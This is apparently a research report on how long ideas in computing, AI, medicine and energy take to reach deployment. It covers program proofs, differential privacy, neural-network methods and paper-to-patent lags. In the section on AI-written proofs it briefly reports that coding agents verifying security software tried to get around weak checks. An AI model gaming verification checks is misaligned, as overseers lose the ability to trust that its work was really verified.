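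The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about, and translated it automatically into the proof software. One proof connected the abstract description to this prototype, and a second connected the prototype to the C code, which programmers had written by hand for speed. About 80 percent of the properties they proved concerned preserving invariants, such as keeping the kernel's lists of running programs intact through every change to its memory. To make the kernel provable, they also limited it to one processor and mostly blocked interruptions while it ran.

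The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code. The whole project, including design and new research tools, took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for about every 300 lines of verified code.

Verifying the seL4 kernel took extra labor but did not slow it down. The team aimed to stay within 10 percent of the performance of the fastest similar kernels, and seL4 ended up faster than other kernels in its family. The guarantee was limited because Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, were correct.

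### Where people used proofs, and why they were rare

The first well-documented deployment of program proofs was on line 14 of the Paris metro, before seL4. The line opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, and engineers had proved the trains' safety software correct using the B method, a descendant of Hoare's logic. Part of the signaling software on the RER A, a Paris commuter line, seems to have had Hoare-style proofs from 1989, which would shorten the lag from 29 years to 20.

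Verified code reached millions of people in 2017, when Mozilla added verified encryption routines to its Firefox browser. Encryption was well suited to verification because its routines are short, rarely change and can expose everyone's data if they are wrong. The added security did not require slower code, and some of the verified routines were faster than those they replaced.

Most software still has no such proof. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, attribute this to the effort of writing proofs by hand, since an expert can spend hours or days on a single step of a difficult proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives two other reasons. Many programming languages lack the mathematical definitions and tools that proofs require, and developers may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

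### Proofs written by AI

By 2026, AI had made some proofs much less work. Kan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, working as a general coding agent, one lemma (a smaller statement within a larger proof) at a time to prove. After each attempt, a proof checker accepted the proof or returned the exact error, and the agent had up to 30 tries. The surrounding software stopped the agent from leaving gaps or dropping a lemma unnoticed.

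The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a modern extension of Hoare's approach that covers programs doing several things at once. It also proved all 217 lemmas about the safety of parts of the standard library of Rust, a widely used programming language. Earlier automatic systems had proved between 12 and 48 percent of their targets, which were mostly easier. Iris's human-written proofs were already public, so Claude may have learned from some of them. The agent also proved all 72 lemmas in a somewhat better test, which used only lemmas that nobody had yet translated into Lean, another proof language.

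Kan and colleagues' agent started from statements that experts had already written. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the right behavior. In another project, agents wrote and verified security software at a twentieth to a fortieth of the usual supervision cost. The checker missed some defects, which the developers found by testing and by reading the specifications. The agents also tried to get around weak checks.

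*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using an existing program as the specification. Agents write a faster version and prove that it always gives the same results. This works well if the original is correct, but otherwise the faster version keeps its mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, also use agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, with proofs that cover hardware details such as interrupts and power failures.

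### What brought them into use

| Idea and first statement | Use | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, 2006 | OnTheMap | 2008 | 2 |
| Differential privacy, 2006 | Google Chrome | 2014 | 8 |
| Differential privacy, 2006 | Apple's iPhones | 2016 | 10 |
| Differential privacy, 2006 | 2020 census tables | 2021 | 15 |
| Hoare's logic, 1969 | Paris metro line 14 | 1998 | 29 |
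| Hoare's logic, 1969 | Firefox encryption | 2017 | 48 |

This report counts the lags for differential privacy from its 2006 definition, because that definition made it possible to measure and limit the risk from any statistic. Counting from Warner's 1965 randomized response, which was a way to run one survey, would add 41 years to each lag.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because it had a legal duty of confidentiality and evidence that its old methods were failing. The same law still applies under the 2026 ban, so the legal duty did not guarantee that this method would survive. Google and Apple had no such duty. They wanted information about their users that would have been awkward to collect openly, and Apple could also use the protection to improve its reputation.

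The Paris metro operator had a strong reason to pay for proofs, because a driverless train has nobody on board to correct a software error. Mozilla could use verified code in Firefox without a tradeoff, because it improved both security and speed. AI may now remove the labor of writing proofs, which would most help developers who already want verified software but can't afford it, and would do less for those who don't want to replace code that seems to work.

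## What the cases share and where they differ

Constitutional AI and direct preference optimization (DPO) stand in the table for the alignment methods that followed RLHF. Lags are in years unless marked.

| Idea | First statement | Working form | First deployment | Wide use | Wait for working form | Wait from working form to deployment | Whole lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 1992 | 1993 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
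| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 1989 | 1993 | late 1990s | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| LSTM, for speech | 1995 | 2006 | 2015 | 2015 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Attention | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| RLHF | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | unclear | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| DPO | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
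| Differential privacy | 2006 | no separate date | 2008 | 2014 | – | – | 2 |
| Program proofs | 1969 | no separate date | 1998 | 2017 | – | – | 29 |

Differential privacy and program proofs have no separate date for a working form because the first well-documented realistic use of each was a deployment. The row for attention uses the date of Google's launch, although Baidu probably deployed attention a year earlier.

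The ideas took between zero and 16 years to reach a working form. Deployment then followed within nine years in all eight cases, and within two years in five of them. The first wait seems to vary more than the second, but this is only moderately certain because it depends partly on which version counts as the working form. If LSTM's working form is the forget gate (2000) instead of CTC (2006), its 20 years split into 5 before it and 15 after. If RLHF's working form is the Atari experiments of 2017, its 11 years split into 6 and 5. With both changes, the two waits vary about equally.

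Recent ideas seem to have taken less time both to reach a working form and to be deployed after that, but the evidence for the first is much weaker. An idea first stated in 2017 is only nine years old in 2026, so it can't be in the table yet if it needs 16 years to reach a working form, as backpropagation did. The recent ideas may also look quick because their histories start late. Attention's wait would be 23 years if its history began with Schmidhuber's fast weights. The shorter wait for deployment is easier to believe, because the older ideas waited four to nine years and an idea that worked by 2017 has had time to wait that long.

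The cases partly support Brooks, who allows ten to twenty years for a new idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM fit that range, and RLHF just misses it. Brooks also describes a "gold rush" after such a demonstration, with major variations on the same idea every six months or so, and alignment methods since 2022 roughly fit that pattern. He allows another twenty years or more for good software to reach mass adoption, but only program proofs took nearly that long, at 19 years from first deployment. Most of the other ideas went into products that already had millions of users.

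### Old algorithms and new datasets

One explanation for the long lags is a lack of suitable data. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross compares the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known breakthroughs.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
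| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Web and news text | 0 |
| Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory, 2011 | Mixture-of-experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games | 2 |

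The algorithms' average age is 18.2 years (109 in total), and the datasets' is 2.7 years (16 in total). Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that prioritizing new ones could speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

The sums are right, but Wissner-Gross counts the two sets of ages from different kinds of event. He describes most of the algorithms as variants of older ones and counts their ages from the older versions. He counts the age of Watson's documents from their latest update, although they included Wikipedia, which had started ten years earlier. Counting GoogLeNet's algorithm from its latest version would make it brand new, because GoogLeNet was designed in 2014.

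A recent dataset also doesn't show that data was the obstacle, because teams often collect data once they have a method that can use it. Google gathered its translation text in the year of the breakthrough. The computers were probably only a few years old as well, so by the same reasoning they would be the limiting factor too. Since Wissner-Gross started from six successes, he could not count datasets that led to no breakthrough.

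Studies of how much computing, algorithms and data each contributed have produced conflicting results. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed about a hundred image recognition models tested on ImageNet and attributed roughly 45 percent of their progress to more computing, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data. Because the analysis covered only progress on ImageNet, it could not measure how much the existence of the dataset had mattered.

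Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found the opposite for small language models. They combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch. The newest data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. Much of the newer data came from better filtering, including programs trained to select useful text. Such filtering is itself an algorithmic idea, so the result doesn't show that old algorithms only needed more text. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

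Souza and colleagues make a narrower argument that fits the image recognition case better. They think open, labeled datasets became decisive once computing was no longer the main obstacle, because researchers could easily test designs on a shared problem. Among 28,393 machine learning papers, those using the small CIFAR-10 collection received more citations in patents. Missing data clearly delayed some other cases too. For example, OpenAI needed customers' requests to train InstructGPT. But the transformer beat earlier systems on an existing translation test, so new data can't explain its arrival.

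### Computing power and the hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because training them mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors did this slowly, since data had to pass through a single channel to and from memory. Graphics processors suited the task much better. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

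Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP and Prolog, languages designed for working with logic. Both were awkward for writing neural networks, so most researchers who worked on neural networks used lower-level languages.

Hooker's argument better explains why researchers were slow to accept deep networks than why products were slow to arrive, since banks were already using neural networks to detect fraud and read checks on the computers of the early 1990s. The word "lottery" also suggests that luck played a larger part in the transformer's success than it did, because the transformer's inventors removed recurrence partly to make better use of existing chips. Changing an algorithm to suit existing chips is usually much cheaper than developing a new generation of chip, which Hooker reports costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years.

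Limited computing can also hide an idea's advantages. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTM networks and transformers with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. They estimate a ratio of about 77 at the amount of computation leading developers used in 2017. Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than half the computation, and the saving did not grow with scale.

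By this account, a researcher with one small computer could easily underestimate the transformer. But the larger figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

Many recent ideas needed little computing to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 methods used in the initial training of two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. About half came from experiments that needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The catalog counts only published experiments, so it understates how much computing the researchers used, although they could probably have managed with less than they used. Even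 so, a shortage of computing can't explain every delay.

### Inventors inside and outside the company

Based on the dates in Barnett's catalog, the methods used in Llama 3 had a median age of 3.4 years when the model came out, and those used in DeepSeek-V3 had a median age of 2.4 years. Some had already appeared in earlier models from the same companies, so they were first used sooner than these ages suggest. The catalog includes only methods that succeeded.

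DeepSeek had developed five of its model's 17 methods itself, and all five were less than a year old. The other 12 had a median age of 3.2 years. Companies seem to adopt their own inventions faster, but they also decide when to publish them, which affects the measured lag. For example, multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once. DeepSeek first described its version in the report on the finished model, so the measured lag is zero, however long the work took. Barnett adds that developers tend to cite their own work more readily than other people's.

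The cases in the opening table suggest that the inventor's employer affects deployment time less than it used to. Outsiders' ideas took six years (backpropagation) and nine years (LSTM) to go from working form to deployment, while AT&T's convolutional network took four. Since 2014, outsiders' ideas have reached deployment about as quickly as insiders' ideas. Attention and DPO, which came from outsiders, took two years and six months respectively, while the insiders' transformer and RLHF took two years each.

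Open code probably helped shorten the lag, since Baidu built its translation system on code from the universities that developed attention. Researchers also increasingly post preprints, making their papers public before a journal accepts them. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much time this saves. In its sample of 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, the models in preprints were 109 days younger when the preprint appeared than the models in journal articles were when the journal received the article. A few months is a large saving if the whole lag is six months, but it can't explain a fall from six years to two.

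### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

The cases suggest that recent ideas can take a long time to reach a working form but are then deployed within about two years. This pattern can be tested on two ideas that were not used to form it.

A mixture-of-experts network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that chooses which of them process each input. If the gate picks two of eight equal experts, the experts do a quarter of the calculations needed to run all eight, but the computer still needs enough memory for all eight. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea in 1991, and *CoSMoEs* (2025) still cites their paper. In 2017, Google researchers published the sparse version, which runs only a few experts for each input, and tested it on large language and translation tasks.

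Microsoft's *Breakthrough Z-Code Mixture of Experts models now live in Translator* announced on 22 March 2022 that customers could use mixture-of-experts models to translate documents, at first by invitation. Microsoft's *New Z-code Mixture of Experts models improve quality, efficiency in Translator* called this the first public demonstration that a company could run translation products on such models. The idea therefore took 26 years to reach a working form and another five to reach a product, 31 in total.

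Mixture-of-experts fits the pattern in its long first wait, but the five years from working form to deployment are too long to fit. The memory needed to hold idle experts may partly explain the delay. Another company may also have used the method earlier without saying so. Wissner-Gross's list gives a much earlier date, 2011, for a variant used in IBM's Watson, but winning a quiz show is not ordinary use, and the variant was not the sparse design that later systems adopted.

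Diffusion models fit better. During training, a computer adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in 2015. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used it to produce realistic pictures five years later, in 2020, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion brought it to the public two years after that, in 2022.

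Image diffusion models ran well on chips developers already had. Researchers have also used diffusion to generate text, where it competes with the transformer's usual method of producing one word at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. The worry is reasonable, but nobody can test it without knowing how well text diffusion would run on chips designed for it.

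### Two admired ideas that stalled

Every idea in the opening table reached a product, so the table can't show whether the factors behind their success were also present in ideas that failed. Capsule networks and neural Turing machines both attracted a lot of research attention, but neither is known to be in wide use.

A capsule is a group of units that describes one object, or part of an object, in a picture. The strength of the group's output represents the chance that the object is present, and the pattern of the output represents details such as its position and angle. Capsules for parts, such as an eye, are meant to connect to capsules for whole objects, such as a face. Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsules in 2011. In 2017 Hinton's group published a working network that matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer parameters than a comparable convolutional network.

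Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that nobody has managed to scale up capsule networks. The best one they found identified 60 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 90 percent for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

Hooker uses capsules as an example of the hardware lottery, because they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed to multiply tables of numbers. Mitterreiter and colleagues found a problem in the design itself. They trained 121 versions and saw no sign that the networks learned how parts make up wholes. The connections between capsules hardly changed from one picture to another. In one version with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. They traced this inactivity to fading error signals, the problem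 LSTM was invented to solve.

Their explanation is better supported, since faster chips would not make an inactive capsule useful. Hardware may still have contributed, because slow experiments make a fault harder to find and fix. LSTM's original design also had a serious fault, but researchers had fixed it by 2000, five years after LSTM was first reported.

Neural Turing machines are a useful comparison with attention because the two ideas appeared a month apart. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), from Google DeepMind, described a network that used a form of attention to choose where to read and write in a separate memory. The network learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples.

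The inventors of the neural Turing machine worked for a company with plenty of data, computing and products, yet the method had problems outside the original experiments. A later paper with the same main title, *Neural Turing Machines* (2016), describes the networks as hard to train and poor at scaling, because each step involves the whole memory. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, report that the available open-source versions were unstable or failed to match the published results. Their own version worked only after they found that the memory's starting values were crucial. *Token Turing Machines* (2022) revived the idea with a transformer in place of the original processing network.

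Attention worked on ordinary sentences in its first paper, while neural Turing machines had succeeded only on artificial tasks. A wealthy employer's resources were not enough to make up for the lack of a working version. However, two famous failures are too few to show how often ideas fail.

### How secrecy shortens the measured lag

Suppose a laboratory has an idea in January 2024, builds it into a product in January 2026 and publishes it that March. The idea took two years to reach users, but its measured lag is minus two months. If the laboratory had published on the day of the launch, the lag would be zero. If it never publishes, the idea doesn't appear in the statistics. For this reason, Barnett's catalog covers only open models, so it misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret.

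OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

Delaying a paper's publication by six months hardly affects a measured lag of 20 years, but six months is longer than the entire measured lag of constitutional AI. The very short lags for methods that companies developed for their own products are therefore the least reliable. Ideas from outside the company are better evidence, because a company can't shorten the measured lag by delaying someone else's paper. Attention and DPO both came from universities and reached products within two years, so delayed publication alone can't explain why recent lags are short.

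### How quickly scientists change models

Scientists adopt new language models much faster than companies have usually adopted new ideas. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models in more than 108,000 papers that cited them and counted a model as adopted only if researchers used it to produce their results. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about 4.0 years, while use of 2023 models peaked after 1.5 years. On average, the time to peak fell by 27 percent with each later release year.

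Part of this fall could come from the short record. The data ended in 2025, so they could not show a 2023 model peaking at four years, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. But the trend weakened only slightly when the analysis included only models with longer records, so the short record probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

Published research has trouble keeping up with this pace. Gabashvili found that among the 2026 evaluations with an identifiable successor model, 97 percent came out after that successor's release. Faster peer review would not solve the problem, because about four fifths of the late journal articles were already out of date when the journal received them.

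This measure tracks how long a finished model stays popular, so it should not be used to estimate how long a new idea takes to reach a product. All 62 models in Trišović's study were transformers. Scientists switched models every few years but kept relying on the transformer, an idea from 2017.

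## Whether computing research is used sooner than medicine and engineering research

The cases compared so far all come from computing, and most are famous successes, so they can't show whether computing is unusually quick to use its research. Tracking large numbers of ordinary papers avoids part of this problem, because most of them never lead to a product. Researchers usually do this by looking for patents that cite the papers. US patent applicants must disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, including research papers, which creates a dated public record. The paper-to-patent lag is the number of years between a paper's publication and the application date of a patent that cites it.

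A patent citation is weak evidence of deployment. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews with 36 inventors, who rated 44 percent of their patents' citations to science as important or very important and another 34 percent as background. Many patents never become products, and research may already be in a product when a patent cites it. For example, one of the papers that patents cite most often is a 1985 description of a tablet that could sense several fingers at once. Apple received a patent citing it in August 2012, but by Cao and colleagues' count the idea had become a product in 2007, 22 years after the paper.

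### Following every paper forward

Cinus, Septiandri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development*, followed 200,000 papers published between 1980 and 2022 in AI, computer vision, databases and related fields. Patents had cited 7.1 percent of the papers, and 11.6 percent had gone into code repositories, where programmers share software. For papers in top general science journals, the figures were 3.8 percent and 0.02 percent. The computing papers cited in patents were unusually prominent. In AI, they made up 4 percent of papers but had received 29 percent of the field's academic citations.

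After correcting for the papers' different ages, Cinus and colleagues estimated that papers took 10 to 15 years to reach patents. Computer vision and language processing papers took about 5 years to reach repositories. Papers in general science journals took 30 years, and this figure appears to be for patents.

The study could estimate a lag of 10 to 15 years even though patents cite few of the papers, because it used survival analysis. This method treats a paper without a patent citation as an unfinished wait. In their earlier study of responsible AI, Septiandri and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method and marked the age at which a paper becomes more likely than not to have reached a patent. Three of them also worked on the larger study, so its lags are probably the same kind of figure.

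An invented field shows how the two numbers can both be correct. It has grown quickly, so it has 100 papers that are 15 years old and 900 that are two years old. Patents cited 2 percent of each group within two years and another 48 of the older papers by year 15, for a total of 68 papers out of 1,000, or 6.8 percent. The estimate for later years comes entirely from the older papers, because the rest have been followed for only two years. The estimated share still uncited is 0.98 after two years and 0.98 × 50/98 = 0.50 after 15 years. The median lag is therefore 15 years, even though patents have cited fewer than 7 percent of the papers.

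This estimate assumes that patents will cite the 900 young papers at the same rate as the 100 old ones, which is doubtful in a field that has grown so much. Septiandri and colleagues suggest that when a topic becomes very popular, papers may multiply faster than patents, which would lower each paper's chance of being cited. If so, the true median for recent papers is longer than the estimate, or half of them may never be cited by a patent.

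The median also mixes up how fast patents cite papers with how many papers they cite. If patents cite 5 percent of a field's remaining uncited papers every year, half of the papers will have a citation after about 13.5 years. At 2.3 percent, this takes about 30 years. Yet the papers cited within the first 15 years get their first citation after a similar time in both fields, on average 7.1 years in the first and 7.6 in the second. The 30-year lag for general science journals could therefore mean mainly that fewer of their papers are relevant to inventors, since these journals also cover subjects such as astronomy that rarely lead to patents.

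The responsible-AI study has the same problem on a smaller scale. It covered 1,747 papers on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. The lag it found between papers and patents, more than eight years, is best read as a lower limit. The papers dated from 2015 to 2022 and the patent records also ended in 2022, so longer lags could not be observed. The share of papers cited by patents ranged from 2.8 percent for accountability to 7.8 percent for sustainability.

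The median lag to repositories was one year, but for fairness and accountability it could exceed five. Only 47 percent of fairness papers and 42 percent of accountability papers had reached a repository, compared with 52 to 55 percent in the other three topics. The median lag is the time it takes half of the papers to reach a repository, so a small difference in the share of papers with code could produce most of this large difference in years.

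Even the one-year figure probably understates how long papers take to be used. The researchers added 57,754 papers to the collection they sampled from because those papers had public code, and they dropped papers with few citations for their age. They also counted a paper as having reached a repository when someone first starred (bookmarked) or forked (copied) its code. This shows some interest from programmers but is a much weaker test than use in a product.

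### Tracing patents back to papers

Cao and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from patents back to papers, because a paper that no patent has cited so far may still be cited later. They took 30,660 patents that cited papers from four leading conferences on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and found that the cited papers were 10.5 years old on average. They repeated the measurement for other areas of computing and compared the results with another team's figures for science as a whole.

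| Research area | Share of papers cited by patents | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 25% | 10 |
| Human–computer interaction | 20.1% | 10.5 |
| Language processing | 11% | 13 |
| General AI conferences | 5% | 17 |
| Science overall | 1.5% | 14.4 |

By this measure, some areas of computing are quicker than science overall, but general AI is slower. The shares are harder to compare because the computing figures come from leading conferences, whereas the figure for science is not limited to leading publications. The share for prominent journals across several sciences is 9.7 percent. In biomedicine, it is 7.7 percent for all papers and 23.3 percent for papers from American institutions. The share for human–computer interaction is well above the figure for all biomedical papers and slightly below the one for American biomedical papers, but it was not itself limited to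 American papers.

The measured lags depend on which patent date is used as the end point. Cao and colleagues describe it in one place as the date a patent was issued and in another as the date its inventors applied for it. The patent office typically takes 24 to 30 months to issue a patent after the application, according to research that Septiandri and colleagues cite. If the 10.5 years run to the issue date, the lag to the application is about eight years.

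The result also depends on which citations are counted. Patents can cite a useful paper for decades, and each late citation raises the average lag. Counting only the first patent to cite each paper reduced the average lag for human–computer interaction from 10.5 years to 7.5. But the 7.5-year figure is too low, because a recent paper is counted only if a patent cited it quickly. Among papers published before 2000, which had more time to be cited, the first citation came after 10.4 years on average.

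The median lag for human–computer interaction grew from about 5 years for patents in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. Some of this growth was inevitable, because the largest of the four conferences began in 1982 and a patent from 1989 could not cite any of its papers more than seven years old. Lags for UbiComp, the youngest of the four, were about three years shorter, but its age would tend to shorten them even if inventors took up its ideas no faster.

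Science as a whole had a similar increase, from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018, which the age of the literature can't easily explain. Inventors may be using older research, or they may just be citing more of it because online search has made old papers much easier to find. The patent data alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Inventors used their own research much sooner than other people's. In 2018 the lag was below 6.3 years when the patent and the paper shared an author, and above 14.6 years when they didn't. Similarly, in Barnett's catalog of language model methods, DeepSeek adopted its own inventions faster than outsiders' ideas. Communication is one likely reason, but people who want to patent their work may also choose more practical research topics.

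### Steps between a paper and a patent

A paper can influence an invention without appearing in the patent. A mathematician's theorem might help a computer scientist design an algorithm, which an engineer then uses in a patented device. The engineer cites the algorithm but may never have heard of the theorem.

In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) measured these indirect connections across 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. A paper is at distance 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on. In the example, the algorithm is at distance 1 and the theorem is at distance 2. If no chain of citations leads from a patent to a paper, the paper is unconnected.

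Computer science and nanotechnology were among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics was the most remote. Patents directly cited 42 percent of the computer science papers that were connected to a patent at all. This figure is compatible with the much lower 7.1 percent in the study by Cinus and colleagues, partly because the 42 percent excludes unconnected papers.

The average delay between paper and patent was 6.66 years at distance 1 and about 20 years at distance 6, so each additional step added about 2.7 years. If steps took equally long in every field, computing research would reach patents sooner because it is fewer steps away. But the delays are averages over all fields, and the age of the AI papers cited in patents suggests that one step can take much longer in some fields than in others. The distances are therefore only weak evidence that computer science research is used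 sooner, although they are good evidence that it is close to invention.

### From research to a billion-dollar industry

The most widely circulated estimate for computing comes from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) charts research areas and the industries that grew out of them, and reports that research led to new kinds of product, which became billion-dollar industries, 10 to 15 years later. The same chapter reprints a passage from a 1995 report that gives the time from initial research to commercial success as "at least 10 years, more often 15."

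The chapter's examples took longer than 10 to 15 years. Serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, but no successful product for recognizing continuous speech on personal computers appeared until 1997. Methods for shading three-dimensional images date from the 1960s and reached consumer products in the 1990s. According to the chapter, every case in the chart took decades to get from first concept to successful market. Some of the difference may be due to counting from the first concept, which can come well before the main research effort. Still, 10 to 15 years looks more like the lower end of the range than the middle.

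The National Research Council chose its examples to show the benefits of research and described them as "illustrative rather than exhaustive." It was also arguing for federal research funding, and officials had used an earlier version of the chart in presentations to Congress. This doesn't make the dates wrong, but a chart of billion-dollar industries can't show how long ordinary research takes to be used or how much of it is never used.

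The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) is more cautious, saying that the time from basic research to commercial impact "varies widely" and is hard to predict. It also describes ideas that faded and came back, including neural networks, program verification and virtual machines. Companies developed virtual machines, which make one computer behave like several, in the 1960s so that many people could share a computer. Academic researchers reinvented the idea in the 1990s, and it became essential to cloud computing. Such ideas have no single time from research to use, because their later success depended on new research as well as the original work.

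### Medicine and energy

The 17-year figure often given for medicine can't be compared with one for computing, because the studies behind it measured different things. *How biomedical papers accumulated their clinical citations* (2024) is a closer match to the large computing studies. It covers 23.3 million papers published between 1940 and 2013 and examines when clinical research first cites a paper. On average, basic research papers had received about 25 citations, or 47 percent of their total, before their first clinical citation. These citation counts can't be converted into years without knowing how fast the citations arrived. The end point is also different, because a clinical trial that cites a paper is still research.

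Drug development has clearer dates. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) put the average time from the first test in people to US approval at about 97 months, or eight years. Companies spent 81 of those months on testing and preparing the application, and the regulator's review took the other 16. They estimated that only about 12 percent of the drugs that entered human testing would be approved. The eight years exclude everything before human testing, including the biological research that suggested the drug might work.

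Energy has some of the longest lags. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced technologies from invention to widespread use and found that they took between 20 and almost 70 years. Research reaches patents much sooner. The economist David Popp found that the lag between clean energy patents and the research they cite had risen from about five years to about eight. After an energy invention is patented, it can still take decades to build the factories and power lines it needs and to find customers.

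### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Field and source | Start | End | What the study counted | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, Cinus and colleagues | Publication | First patent citation | Papers with and without citations | 10–15 |
| Human–computer interaction, Cao and colleagues | Publication | Citing patent | Cited papers only | 10.5 |
| Computing, National Research Council | Initial research | Billion-dollar industry | Selected successes | 10–15 |
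| Drugs, DiMasi and colleagues | First test in people | Approval | Drug development | 8 |
| Clean energy, Popp | Publication | Citing patent | Cited papers only | 5, later 8 |
| Energy, Gross and colleagues | Invention | Widespread use | Selected successes | 20 to almost 70 |

Sorting this table by the last column would be a mistake. It would put drugs ahead of computing, even though the count for drugs starts when a company already has a compound ready to test in people, and the count for computing starts when a paper comes out. The end points differ just as much, since a count may end at a patent application, which can come years before a product, or at a billion-dollar industry, which usually comes years after one.

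The two computing lags of 10 to 15 years agree only by coincidence. The patent lag is an estimate of when half of all papers will have a patent citation, including papers that nobody may ever use. The industry lag is how long some of the most successful ideas took to create an industry. The patent lag would be shorter if the study covered only successful papers, and the industry lag would be longer if that study included failed ideas.

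Drugs and the machine learning cases can be compared somewhat more fairly by counting from a drug's first human trial and from an idea's working form. These stages are roughly similar, since the drug and the idea both exist but are still unproven in practice. The eight machine learning ideas with known dates took a median of two years from working form to first deployment, compared with an average of eight years for drugs. Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM took between four and nine years, though, so the older computing ideas were not clearly faster than drugs. The comparison is still rough, because a drug's first human trial mainly tests its safety, and many drugs at that stage turn out not to work.

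### The same idea in photo search and eye clinics

Comparing the same idea in two fields removes much of this difficulty. In May 2013, Google released its photo search, which relied on a convolutional network. On 11 April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which also uses convolutional networks. IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first medical device that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

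Medicine was therefore just under five years behind photo search. The gap is the same whether convolutional networks are dated from 1979, 1989 or 2012, because both products are measured from the same year.

The dates suggest that regulation was not the main cause of the five-year difference. The trial that supported the authorization began in January 2017, about 44 months after the launch of photo search, so roughly three quarters of the difference had built up by then. The FDA's decision came 15 months later, and its formal review took about three of those months.

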